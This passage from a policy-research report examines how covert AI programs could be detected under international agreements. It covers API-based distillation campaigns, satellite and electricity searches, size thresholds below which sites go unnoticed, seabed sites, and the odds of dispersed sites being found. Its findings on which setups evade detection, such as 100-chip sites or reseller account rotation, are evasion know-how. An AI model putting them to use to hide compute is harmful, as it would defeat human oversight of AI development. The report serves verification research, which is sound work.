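Other companies sometimes helped by confirming that they had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The content of the requests also helped. One such request would have looked harmless, but many were variations on the same prompt, aimed at one narrow ability and sent tens of thousands of times.

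Anthropic's account is detailed, but the company has an interest in the outcome. It competes with these laboratories and argues in the same post that their behavior strengthens the case for export controls. The number of campaigns that went unnoticed is also unknown. The case shows at least that thousands of false accounts can get past a provider's identity checks, and that a provider can still connect many of them afterwards.

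A research program the size of the running example would need far more output than these laboratories used. If each exchange produced 444 tokens, the median in the coding-agent data described earlier, the 16 million exchanges would total about 7 billion tokens, which the running example's chips would generate in about 11 minutes. To buy as much output as those chips produce from a hosted model through 24,000 accounts, each account would have to make about 87,000 requests a day, or about one every second. Even if the laboratories' exchanges were ten times longer than assumed, the chips would generate the same number of tokens in under two hours.

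Nobody would notice spending as small as the $18,000 behind the Claude agents' work on supervising stronger models. Monitoring the volume of use can therefore reveal an attempt to replace a large cluster with hosted access, but not a few agents working on a well-chosen problem.

### Telling prohibited research from ordinary work

Research agents would probably be harder to recognize than distillation. Distillation needs large numbers of similar requests, whereas an agent's requests change as it reads, writes code and fixes errors. Programmers at companies that build ordinary products with AI do much of the same work. The agreement may also permit some research, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, so the same code might be legal in one project and part of a violation in another.

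The November rule mostly avoids this problem because it depends on who the customer is. Its one exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what users see on social media. To apply that exception, a data center has to find out what its customer is doing or take the customer's word for it. An agreement that banned certain kinds of research would create the same difficulty with every customer.

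Even a good detector would produce many false alarms because violations would be rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million accounts belong to a prohibited program, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 prohibited accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, or roughly 110 innocent accounts for each prohibited one. Someone would then have to look more closely at all of them.

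Looking more closely reduces customers' privacy. Prompts can contain medical questions, legal advice and details of unreleased products, and the resellers in Anthropic's case had unrelated customers mixed in with the laboratories. Inspecting rented chips would be even more intrusive, since the provider would have to access the customer's machines and might see its models and data. Customers with valuable secrets would resist this, and some governments would suspect that inspectors were using the agreement to spy on their companies.

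Some checks reveal less about a customer's work. Much of the evidence that identified the three laboratories came from payment details, network addresses and timing, so a provider could begin with these and read content only when several accounts appeared to be connected. Koopmanschap and Barten also list cryptographic methods that let a company prove what training it ran without revealing the details. But these methods check training the company has declared, and wouldn't show what an agent was trying to discover.

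### How quickly a provider can act

A provider that does find a violation can stop it much faster than inspectors could close a hidden site. It can block an account or switch off a customer's chips remotely, and it may have logs that identify the people involved. A program that rented 100 sites from one provider could lose them all within minutes. If it used 100 providers, each would have to act, so a regulator would need a way to alert them all at once.

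Blocking an account doesn't always end the activity. Anthropic found that the resellers replaced banned accounts with new ones. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign continued, and Anthropic followed it through to the model's launch. When a new version of Claude came out during that time, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on the account types the resellers exploited most often, such as education and start-up accounts, and shares warning signs with other laboratories and cloud companies. Blocking an account also can't recover findings or code that a customer has already copied elsewhere.

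Providers also have to be willing to act, and one that depends on a single large customer has a strong reason not to ask questions. Nvidia seems to have recognized a version of this problem. It told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). A government may own the provider or be able to order it to stay silent, so renting exposes private groups more than states that have their own clouds.

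## How small must a site be before searches miss it?

If a covert program owns its chips instead of renting them, no cloud provider has records of the work, and inspectors have to find the buildings. Searchers can probably find most undisguised sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents using public sources. A site with 1,000 looks much like a hospital or a supermarket from outside, and a site with 100 has almost no visible features that set it apart. The evidence for these size estimates is thin, and intelligence agencies may find smaller sites than public searchers can.

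False alarms matter as well as missed sites, because someone has to investigate every suspicious building, and a search for small data centers could produce thousands of them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a similar problem in the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet Union offered three, partly because inspections were also a chance to spy. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government would accept, rather than results from seismology.

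### What searchers look for

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten methods and groups them by how much access they need. Satellites need the least, since no one on the ground has to cooperate.

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and a large site needs equipment outside the building to get rid of it. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Analysts can also estimate a site's size from its fans. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. But the estimate can be far off if analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in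 Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

Amazon's standard data center buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet each can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into less space. For now, even a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents may lack outdoor fans, the most useful visible sign.

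Infrared images also show heat, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly. But they doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centers from others. A satellite search therefore produces a list of candidates, and inspectors need other evidence to show that any of them breaks an agreement.

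Drones and aircraft can photograph a building from an angle and in much finer detail. They still show only the outside, and a government can close its airspace to them.

Electricity records offer a different signal, because a data center's demand is high and nearly flat, while most commercial buildings use more power at some hours than at others. Cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges, cryptocurrency mines and factories that run continuously also have high, nearly flat demand. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists energy monitoring among the methods that need little or no access, but Koopmanschap and Barten say that it needs the cooperation of utilities. If they are right, the method is much weaker against a state, which can decide what its utilities share.

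Public documents can reveal a site before it opens. In the United States, data centers normally need air quality permits because their backup diesel generators pollute. The permit lists the number and capacity of the generators, and the application may also include blueprints and the owner's name. Not every local government publishes these documents, and rules vary even more between countries. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes checking many kinds of records together, including building permits, requests for grid connections, server imports and job advertisements. A smaller site leaves fewer records, since it employs fewer people and attracts less attention.

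Koopmanschap and Barten also briefly consider internet traffic monitoring and ground-level sensing. Analysts who monitor traffic would learn little even about a training cluster, because its heavy traffic stays inside the site. Research agents would probably be harder still to identify this way, since they send out so little data. Sensors can pick up vibration and noise from cooling equipment, including at underground sites, but only from nearby, so they can help confirm a suspicion about one place but can't be used to search a whole country.

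### From 10,000 chips to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten rate four groups of methods against sites of different sizes, measured in H100-equivalents. They assume nobody is trying to hide the site.

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Aerial images | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Electricity records | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
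| Documents and human sources | Works | Works | Partly works | Partly works |

The ratings fall because smaller sites need less distinctive equipment and resemble a larger number of ordinary buildings. The next table gives the underlying figures, assuming about 1 kW per H100-equivalent.

| Site size | Power | Typical cooling | US commercial buildings with similar cooling | Data centers worldwide above this power |
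|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Towers on 43% of buildings over 18,500 m², 3% of the rest | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 100 kW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that looks too big for its building. The chips fit into roughly 2,000 m², less than a third of a soccer field, but cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW and usually serve much larger buildings. Searchers can therefore look for rows of tall cooling towers next to a small building.

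The electricity records are less distinctive. The estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers dates from 2023 and is probably too low, because it misses many company-owned and Chinese facilities. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,300 MW. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals can also draw similar amounts of power. Even so, a well-funded search could work through a list of a few thousand places.

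At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment consists of long boxes on a roof or a concrete pad, like those at hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-sized offices. The country has nearly 6 million commercial buildings, so the 3% shown in the table as having chillers amounts to more than 170,000 buildings. Searchers could shorten that list by combining images with electricity records, since a building that looks ordinary may use an unusual amount of power at night. But many of the remaining buildings would be hospitals and cold stores, which also run around the clock.

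A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-meter container and uses the same air-conditioning as an ordinary business. Its demand of 100 kW is similar to that of a mid-sized commercial customer, and the United States has millions of those. If a screening program wrongly flagged 1% of just one million of them, inspectors would have 10,000 places to check. To limit inspections to the seven a year that the US government wanted in 1963, the program could wrongly flag no more than 0.0007% of those million customers.

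The smallest site rated has 100 H100-equivalents, far above the draft agreement's declaration threshold of 16. A site with 16 would draw about 16 kW, roughly as much as two home car chargers. If searchers can't find a site of 100 using images and electricity records, they won't find one of 16 that way either.

These floors are limits on power and equipment, so more chips fit below them as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents and 824 MW of power for computing equipment, or about 0.8 kW per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 10 MW of power for computing equipment supports more than 12,000 H100-equivalents.

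### The test behind the 10 MW floor

The estimate of how small a data center must be for satellite searches to miss it comes from a single analysis, a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed four smaller ones, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university's computing cluster.

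Those four were the only sites below 10 MW in the sample. The classifier was therefore not tested on any site between 3.2 and 10 MW (about 3,200 to 10,000 H100-equivalents), and the smallest site it can detect could be anywhere in that range. Four sites are also too few to show that satellite images never reveal small data centers.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites the sample contained or how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centers. A classifier that finds every large data center is still of limited use in a real search if it also flags thousands of factories.

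### How much a public search has found

Epoch AI's database is the best public example of an actual search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it had located facilities holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Coverage has clearly grown since then. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the first counts chips rather than capacity.

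Searchers could find more than either percentage suggests. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, most of them in the United States, and generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. Many of the chips it hasn't located are probably in places it hasn't looked. A government could examine smaller and older sites, use better satellites and demand records that the public can't see.

In another way, Epoch AI has an easier task than inspectors would, because it often starts with a company announcement or a news report. For example, it first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from *The New York Times*. Its researchers knew that some were in Madison County, so they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings there with an Amazon data center in Indiana. They have also found sites by chance, including Amazon and Microsoft ones near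 a Meta data center they were studying. All of these companies were building openly. Inspectors looking for a secret site might have no announcement to narrow the search to one county.

### Sites that someone is trying to hide

Deliberate concealment lets a site be at least ten times larger and still be missed. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They rate images and electricity records as only partly effective against a hidden site of 100,000 and ineffective against one of 10,000. Whistleblowers and other human sources could help, because they don't depend on how a building looks.

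The upper end is even less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest a very rough maximum of about a million chips for a hidden cluster, based on how many chips might have no traceable owner. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. That estimate is for the total diverted, not the size of any one site, and assumes a competent effort starting a year before an agreement.

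A state that can hide a site this large has less need to disperse its chips. Failing to find small sites is therefore only part of the detection problem, and for states it may be the smaller part.

Koopmanschap and Barten say that Clymer's analysis shows detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents but doesn't establish the smallest site that searchers could find. More effort might reveal smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have abilities beyond those in published research. Koopmanschap and Barten also describe active concealment as under-investigated. Their range of 10,000 to 100,000 is a judgment about what the methods can do, since no one has published a trial in which one team hid a data center and another tried to find it.

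### The seabed as a test case

Researchers have closely studied the seabed as a hiding place. Microsoft kept a capsule of 864 servers underwater off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander now operates commercial capsules off Hainan. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, published in September 2026, considers whether a state could secretly train a frontier model in such capsules. Its hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw 150 to 200 MW and need 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, spread over about 2 to 9 hectares.

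Such a cluster would be hard to find once it was running. Currents in most coastal waters would carry the heat away before the surface warmed noticeably. Sea temperature naturally varies by about 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in steadier regions, which would mask a small rise. The rise would stand out only in shallow or very calm water, at roughly 0.7 °C or more.

Sound is slightly more promising. The cluster's transformers would hum steadily at 100 or 120 Hz, and an underwater microphone might pick this up from 5 to 20 km away. But a country's territorial sea extends about 22 km from its coast, so the microphone would usually have to be inside it. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at these frequencies. A sonar survey could identify the object, but according to the study, this is so intrusive that an agreement would need to provide for it explicitly.

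Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables that a large cluster would need. The capsules would probably come from shipyards that can build submarine hulls, and about 14 to 17 countries have such shipyards. Analysts already use satellites to follow ships and monitor shipyards.

Repairing a seabed cluster would create more chances to detect it. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Many common network faults need someone to unplug, clean or replace a part by hand. A state could install many spares, but the study predicts that repair work would leave visible signs at the surface throughout the cluster's life. It concludes that a state is less likely to use the seabed than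 underground sites or ordinary-looking industrial buildings, but doesn't rule it out.

The maintenance problem would be less severe for research agents, because a fault in one copy of a model needn't stop the others. Fewer than 1% of the servers in Microsoft's underwater capsule failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, though the capsule contained no GPUs. But even a small underwater site would need a capsule, a cable and a ship, which would make its construction conspicuous. Going underwater would also offer little benefit, because a small site on land is already hard to distinguish from its neighbors.

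### What searchers would find in the running example

If the 10,000 H100-equivalents in the running example were all at one undisguised site, they would draw about 10 MW, and searchers would probably find the site by its cooling equipment. The main exception would be a building like Amazon's, which has no obvious fans outside.

Ten sites of 1,000 would draw about 1 MW each and would all be smaller than the largest data center that Clymer's classifier missed. Aerial images, electricity records and permits might each narrow the search, but inspectors would have to visit many unrelated buildings or have some other reason to suspect the right ones.

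If the program were split into 100 sites of 100, images and electricity records would no longer help searchers find the sites, even if the organizer did nothing to disguise them. Splitting it further, into 625 sites of 16, would therefore give no extra protection against these methods.

The training sites described earlier would be hard to find from either their power use or satellite images. The reinforcement learning site, with about 1,800 H100-equivalents, would draw 1.8 MW, less than the 3.2 MW site that the classifier missed. The pretraining site, with 200 chips, would draw about 200 kW.

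## Does using many sites make the whole effort easier or harder to discover?

Splitting a covert program makes each site harder to find, but the organizer must keep more sites, staff, purchases and repairs secret. For a private group, the extra exposure probably outweighs the benefit of having smaller sites. For a state, whether splitting helps depends mostly on how many people know what the sites are for and how loyal those people are, and little evidence has been published about either.

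### The chance of finding at least one site

Suppose a program has n sites, and searchers have the same chance, p, of finding each one in a given year. Suppose also that the sites are independent, so that finding one doesn't help searchers find another. The chance that a site stays hidden is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them do is that number multiplied by itself n times. So:

Chance of finding at least one site = 1 − (1 − p)^n

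The most scattered layout in the running example has 625 sites. If p is 0.5%, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.995^625, or about 96%. If p is 0.01%, the chance is about 6%.

The last column of the table compares a dispersed program with a single large site that has a 90% chance of discovery. It shows the yearly chance of discovery per small site at which the dispersed program would also have a 90% chance of losing at least one site.

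| Number of sites | Chance of at least one find if p = 0.01% | Chance of at least one find if p = 0.5% | Value of p that matches a single site with a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 5% | 21% |
| 100 | 1% | 39% | 2.3% |
| 625 | 6% | 96% | 0.37% |

Using 625 small sites reduces the organizer's risk of any discovery only if each one is nearly 250 times less likely to be found than a single large site.

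The risk also grows with time. If each site has a 0.01% chance of being found each year, the chance of finding at least one of the 625 sites rises from 6% in one year to about 46% in ten. A covert program might need that long. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's AI chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and the running example has far fewer chips. Using twice as many sites would halve the time needed for a fixed amount of computing, but the formula would give the same chance of discovery, and the organizer would have to make twice as many purchases and installations.

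Nobody has published a measured value of p. For sites this small, satellite images and electricity records add almost nothing to p, so it depends mainly on people, money and repairs. Specialists disagree about the overall risk. The AI Futures Project reports in *Additional research for Plan A* that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects.

### Repairs and staff

Rahman calculates from Meta's Llama 3.1 training run that AI chips have about one hardware failure per 50,000 hours of use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) uses the same rate to predict about 96 failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 chips. The paper reports finding no failure data specific to inference, so it treats the rate as only a rough guide.

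At that rate, 10,000 H100s would have about 1,750 failures a year, wherever they were. In one building, a resident crew could handle the five or so failures a day. Across 625 sites, each site would have a failure about every four months, and someone would have to travel there unless a remote restart fixed it.

Rahman argues that a dispersed program therefore needs a much larger team than a single secure facility, and that its exposure grows in proportion to the number of sites. But Rahman gives no staff numbers, and repairs alone wouldn't require many people. If each technician made one visit every working day, about eight could handle all 1,750 failures. Each would look after nearly 80 sites, so one informer could expose an eighth of the network. Buying and installing the equipment would take more people, and landlords, electricians and delivery companies would see some of the sites without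 knowing their purpose.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the people who might know about undeclared chips, including researchers, the officials who ordered the project, construction and maintenance staff, suppliers, and employees in finance, procurement and legal departments. Large AI projects have involved hundreds of people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Meta credited 529 to Llama 3.

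Using research agents would leave fewer researchers who could report a program, but according to the same paper, people may still lead projects and maintain data centers. Dispersal would also add technicians and suppliers who could report it. The paper suggests requiring developers to train automated engineers to refuse prohibited work and report it. An organizer could have that training removed, but whoever removed it could also report the program.

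### Purchases

At the prices Rahman uses, the hardware for the running example would cost about $500 million, or about $800,000 per site. Rahman thinks investigators could easily detect private spending on this scale in a market economy. Splitting the spending into small payments might not hide it, because money-laundering investigators already look for transactions split to stay below reporting limits.

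The record on chip smuggling is less encouraging. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts allegations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025. It estimates the true total at 660,000, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. All the chips in the running example would be about 1.5% of the central estimate.

The gap between the two numbers depends heavily on Epoch AI's assumption that authorities and journalists have detected between 10% and 80% of the diverted computing, with a median of 25%. Epoch AI based this range partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The two largest alleged schemes account for almost 90% of the computing in its list of diversion cases. Large schemes may make up most of the smuggling, or they may just be easier to notice. If they are easier to notice, the list is little help in estimating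 how often investigators would catch a program that bought 16 chips at a time.

### When sites share suppliers and staff

Real sites wouldn't be independent, because one organizer would probably use the same suppliers and technicians for many of them. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat smuggler can reveal earlier deals, which is one reason it assumes a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades.

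Suppose the 625 sites form 25 groups of 25, and the sites in each group share a supplier and repair crew. If investigators have a 0.5% chance of discovering each group in a year, the chance of at least one discovery is about 12%, compared with 96% if the sites were independent and each had the same 0.5% chance. But each discovery of a group exposes 25 sites, so an average of about three sites are lost per year in both cases. A supplier that serves 25 sites may also be easier to catch than one that serves a single site, which would raise the 12% figure.

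Uncertainty about p also matters, because agreement designers who put a single average into the formula would be too confident of catching a program. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, depending on how disciplined the organizer is. The average is about 0.5%, but the chance of finding at least one site is 53%, because discovery is almost certain if p is 1% and unlikely if it is 0.01%.

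The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that inspectors might find evidence at one site that reveals the whole network, although an organizer could make the connections hard to trace. Rahman, whose research MIRI previewed in a blog post, agrees that a single site could expose the rest, but recommends inspecting all suspected sites at the same time because some training methods can continue after losing a few sites.

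Research agents depend on one another even less than training sites do. Losing one of 625 sites would reduce the program's capacity by 0.16%, and agents at the other sites could keep working. To do serious damage to the program, inspectors would need records or witnesses from the first site they found.

### What a single find would prove

A site with 16 H100-equivalents is within the draft agreement's threshold if it operates alone. But the draft treats separate chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", so the 625 sites would be breaking the rule as a group. Inspectors would have to show that the sites were working together. MIRI and Rahman recognize this problem for training networks, where the owner of a discovered site could deny doing anything prohibited.

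The link between sites may be harder to prove for research agents, because the sites exchange little data and a publicly available model writing code looks much like ordinary software development. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, which often creates a paper trail. Agents' saved sessions could provide a similar trail if the organizer kept them.

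If only one find in ten produced proof, the yearly chance of proving a violation at any given site would fall from 0.5% to 0.05%. Across 625 independent sites, inspectors would have a 96% chance of finding at least one site but only about a 27% chance of proving at least one violation.

An agreement could make proof less important by penalizing a refusal to cooperate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, and suggests that an AI agreement could define refusal itself as a violation. This wouldn't help if the owner let inspectors in and had a believable explanation for the chips.

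### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

Scher's paper catalogs 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research and puts whistleblowers first among those aimed at covert projects. The usual model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rahman reports that the Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export controls.

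Programs that use human sources, such as spies and whistleblowers, need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart rate them as highly feasible within a year. The rating covers how soon governments could use these sources but doesn't measure how many secret projects they would uncover.

A reward paid from fines works best when the authority can fine the violator. If a government were running the secret program, other countries would probably have to pay the reward themselves and protect the informant. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

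A government can also monitor its employees' communications. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes sending employees on regular visits to a building that foreign inspectors have secured, so that their own government can't tell who reported something. But inspectors have to know whom to invite, and the technicians at an undeclared site might not appear on any list. The paper says it is unclear how effective whistleblower programs are, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

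Intelligence agencies don't need the other government's cooperation. They could examine payments and intercept communications, and Scher also suggests sting operations to catch chip owners willing to rent or sell to a covert project. But Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programs were, because it needs relatively few chips and its other inputs leave little physical trace.

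### Inspections at short notice

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, and the host has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no country has ever demanded one.

Rahman cites a more active precedent, the New START treaty, which allowed the United States and Russia to each inspect the other's nuclear facilities up to 18 times a year. Rahman describes this limit as the number of inspections that took place every year between 2011 and 2022, but the visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Inspectors went to facilities that the two governments had declared, so these visits are weak evidence of how well inspections would find secret sites.

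Random inspections would be almost useless against small sites. Suppose the 625 sites are hidden among a million businesses with similar electricity use. Eighteen random visits a year would have about a 1% chance of reaching at least one of them. To give each site the 0.37% chance that matches a single large site, inspectors would need about 3,700 visits a year. Inspections are more useful for following up a tip from a whistleblower, a bank or an intelligence agency.

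### Rahman's ratings

Rahman rates six measures for countering dispersed training. The ranking would probably be similar for research agents, except that bandwidth limits would hinder them much less.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
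| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Memory threshold for registering clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four. The low rating for whistleblowers against states is hard to reconcile with MIRI's blog post from April 2026, a month before the paper. The post calls it "impossible to guarantee" that no technician would report the network and that every site would stay hidden from foreign intelligence, and concludes that such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. The paper is more doubtful about whistleblowers against states because one country's whistleblower program can't easily reach insiders in another.

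Part of the difference comes from network size. The post describes tens of thousands of sites, while the largest network in the paper's main cost estimates has 4,706. If each site had a 0.01% chance of being found in a year, searchers would have about an 86% chance of finding at least one of 20,000 sites, but only a 6% chance with 625. The post also considers several measures together, and Rahman expects a combination to work much better than any one alone. Still, the lower rating is the safer assumption for designers worried about a state, because even a small chance of a leak makes secrecy "impossible to guarantee".

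### Bitcoin mining in China after the ban

The closest real example of large-scale dispersed computing under a ban is Bitcoin mining in China. Miners run specialized machines that compete to add transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and earn new coins. China had about half of the world's mining capacity before the government banned mining in June 2021, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*.

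Researchers measure Bitcoin mining capacity by hashrate, the number of calculations per second, and estimate its location from miners' internet addresses. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that China's share of the global total fell to practically zero in July and August 2021, jumped to 22.29% in September, and was still 21.11% in January 2022. The center doubts that miners could have rebuilt so much in a month, and thinks many had kept operating and used foreign proxy servers to hide their location until they felt safer. Small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity also helped miners avoid the authorities.

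The activity has lasted for years. Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) cites an estimate that China had 14.05% of the world's hashrate in late 2025, or about 145 exahashes (billion billion calculations) per second. That was almost five times the September 2021 rate, although newer machines do more calculations with the same electricity. If Chinese miners used about as much electricity per calculation as American ones, they would need very roughly 4,000 MW, hundreds of times the running example's 10 MW.

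Equipment sales also pointed to the revival of Bitcoin mining in China. Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban* reports that Canaan, a large maker of mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. Sales figures can therefore show that a banned activity is growing even when nobody has located the sites. These figures were available because miners could still buy machines from a company that reported its sales. An agreement that tracked AI chips would make the chips harder to buy, so there would be fewer ordinary sales to examine.

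In one respect, the comparison makes dispersed computing look easier to detect than it would be with research agents. Miners have to connect to a public network, so outsiders can estimate their total capacity without finding any machines. Research agents don't add to any public total, so outsiders might not learn that a covert program existed.

In other respects, mining was easier to hide than a covert AI program would be. Its many operators were independent, so catching one revealed little about the others, whereas an AI program would have a common organizer and probably some common suppliers. Chinese authorities may also have tolerated some of the mining. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025) describes miners using cheap electricity and surplus data center space in provinces such as Xinjiang, which doesn't suggest a determined search.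 Rival governments would have stronger reasons to look for a secret AI program, but they would be looking from outside the country, without the police powers China had over its miners.

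## What does dispersal do to thresholds based on site size?

Thresholds based on site size are much less effective against a dispersed program. A program can legally stay under a high threshold, and inspectors can't reliably find the small sites that exceed a low one. A low threshold is still useful, because more of the sites that inspectors do find will be violations in themselves. Counting a program's total chips instead of its sites works better, because spreading chips over more buildings doesn't change the total.

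### Thresholds and the detection floor

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Four set thresholds, and three of those limit processing speed. The table converts the speed limits to H100-equivalents, using the draft agreement's figure of 990 trillion operations per second for one H100. It also includes two US rules. The last column is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's ratings of how well searches work at different sizes.

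| Rule | Limit in H100-equivalents | Above the limit | Least splitting that keeps the running example within it | Can searchers find an undisguised site this big? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023 to 2025) | 101,000 | Owner must report | None | Yes |
| Aguirre, upper limit | 101,000 | Prohibited | None | Yes |
| Miotti and colleagues, upper limit | 10,100 | Prohibited | None | Mostly |
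| Aguirre, lower limit | 1,010 | License needed | 10 sites of 1,000 | Sometimes |
| US remote-access rule (November 2026) | 760 | License needed to serve restricted companies | 14 sites of about 714 | Sometimes |
| Miotti and colleagues, lower limit | 101 | License needed | 100 sites of 100 | Rarely |
| Scher and colleagues | 16 | Monitored facilities only | 625 sites of 16 | Rarely |

Searches alone could probably enforce the three highest limits, but the running example, a program with 10,000 H100-equivalents, could comply with all three without splitting up. The four lower limits would force it to split into sites too small for searches to find reliably. If the organizer disguises the sites, the detection floor rises to somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000, and it becomes doubtful that searches could enforce even the 10,100 limit.

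Limits on training don't solve the problem, because they count the operations used to train a model, and running an agent adds none. Rahman lists the main limits: 10²⁶ operations in the executive order and in California's SB 53, 10²⁵ in the EU AI Act, and 10²⁴ in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The agents' experiments count, but they can be tiny. The draft requires no approval for training below 10²² operations. A 30-minute experiment on one H200, like those in the study of automated safety researchers, uses at most about 2 × 10¹⁸, more than 5,000 times less. The draft relies on its ban on certain research to cover such work.

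### How the draft agreement defines a cluster

The draft's limit of 16 applies to a "covered chip cluster", and MIRI published the full definition in April 2026. Chips count toward the same total if they meet any one of three tests:

- They are "physically co-located".
- The bandwidth between their separate machines adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

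MIRI explains that the drafters wanted a bandwidth limit that ordinary people would never exceed by accident. They chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links inside AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center. At the time, developers considered such connections far too slow for training.

Inference uses far less bandwidth than this limit. The text for 72 busy chips takes about 12 Mbit/s, roughly 1/2,000 of the limit, and all 10,000 chips in the running example would send at most 1.6 Gbit/s. If the test counts the capacity of each connection instead of the traffic on it, 250 sites with 100 Mbit/s connections would reach 25 Gbit/s. But 250 unrelated businesses with similar connections and a few AI chips each would also reach it, so the drafters presumably didn't intend that reading.

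The third test does cover a dispersed program, so, as MIRI points out, the draft had always prohibited dispersed training. But proving that the sites work together is difficult.

The wording is also less clear for research agents than for training. Sites that train one model share a workload however the rule is read, but agents at different sites may work on separate problems and exchange a few reports a day, which an organizer could describe as separate workloads. Drafters could make the rule clearer by basing it on whether one organizer directs the sites, but inspectors would still need records or witnesses to establish this.

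### Would a lower limit help?

Lowering the limit to eight H100-equivalents would still allow capable agents, because eight H100s can run a compressed copy of DeepSeek-R1. Its weights would fit on five. To exclude models of R1's size, the limit would have to be about four, and Rahman notes that a standard research workstation has four to eight chips. A limit that low would burden universities, hospitals and small companies without helping inspectors find hidden sites.

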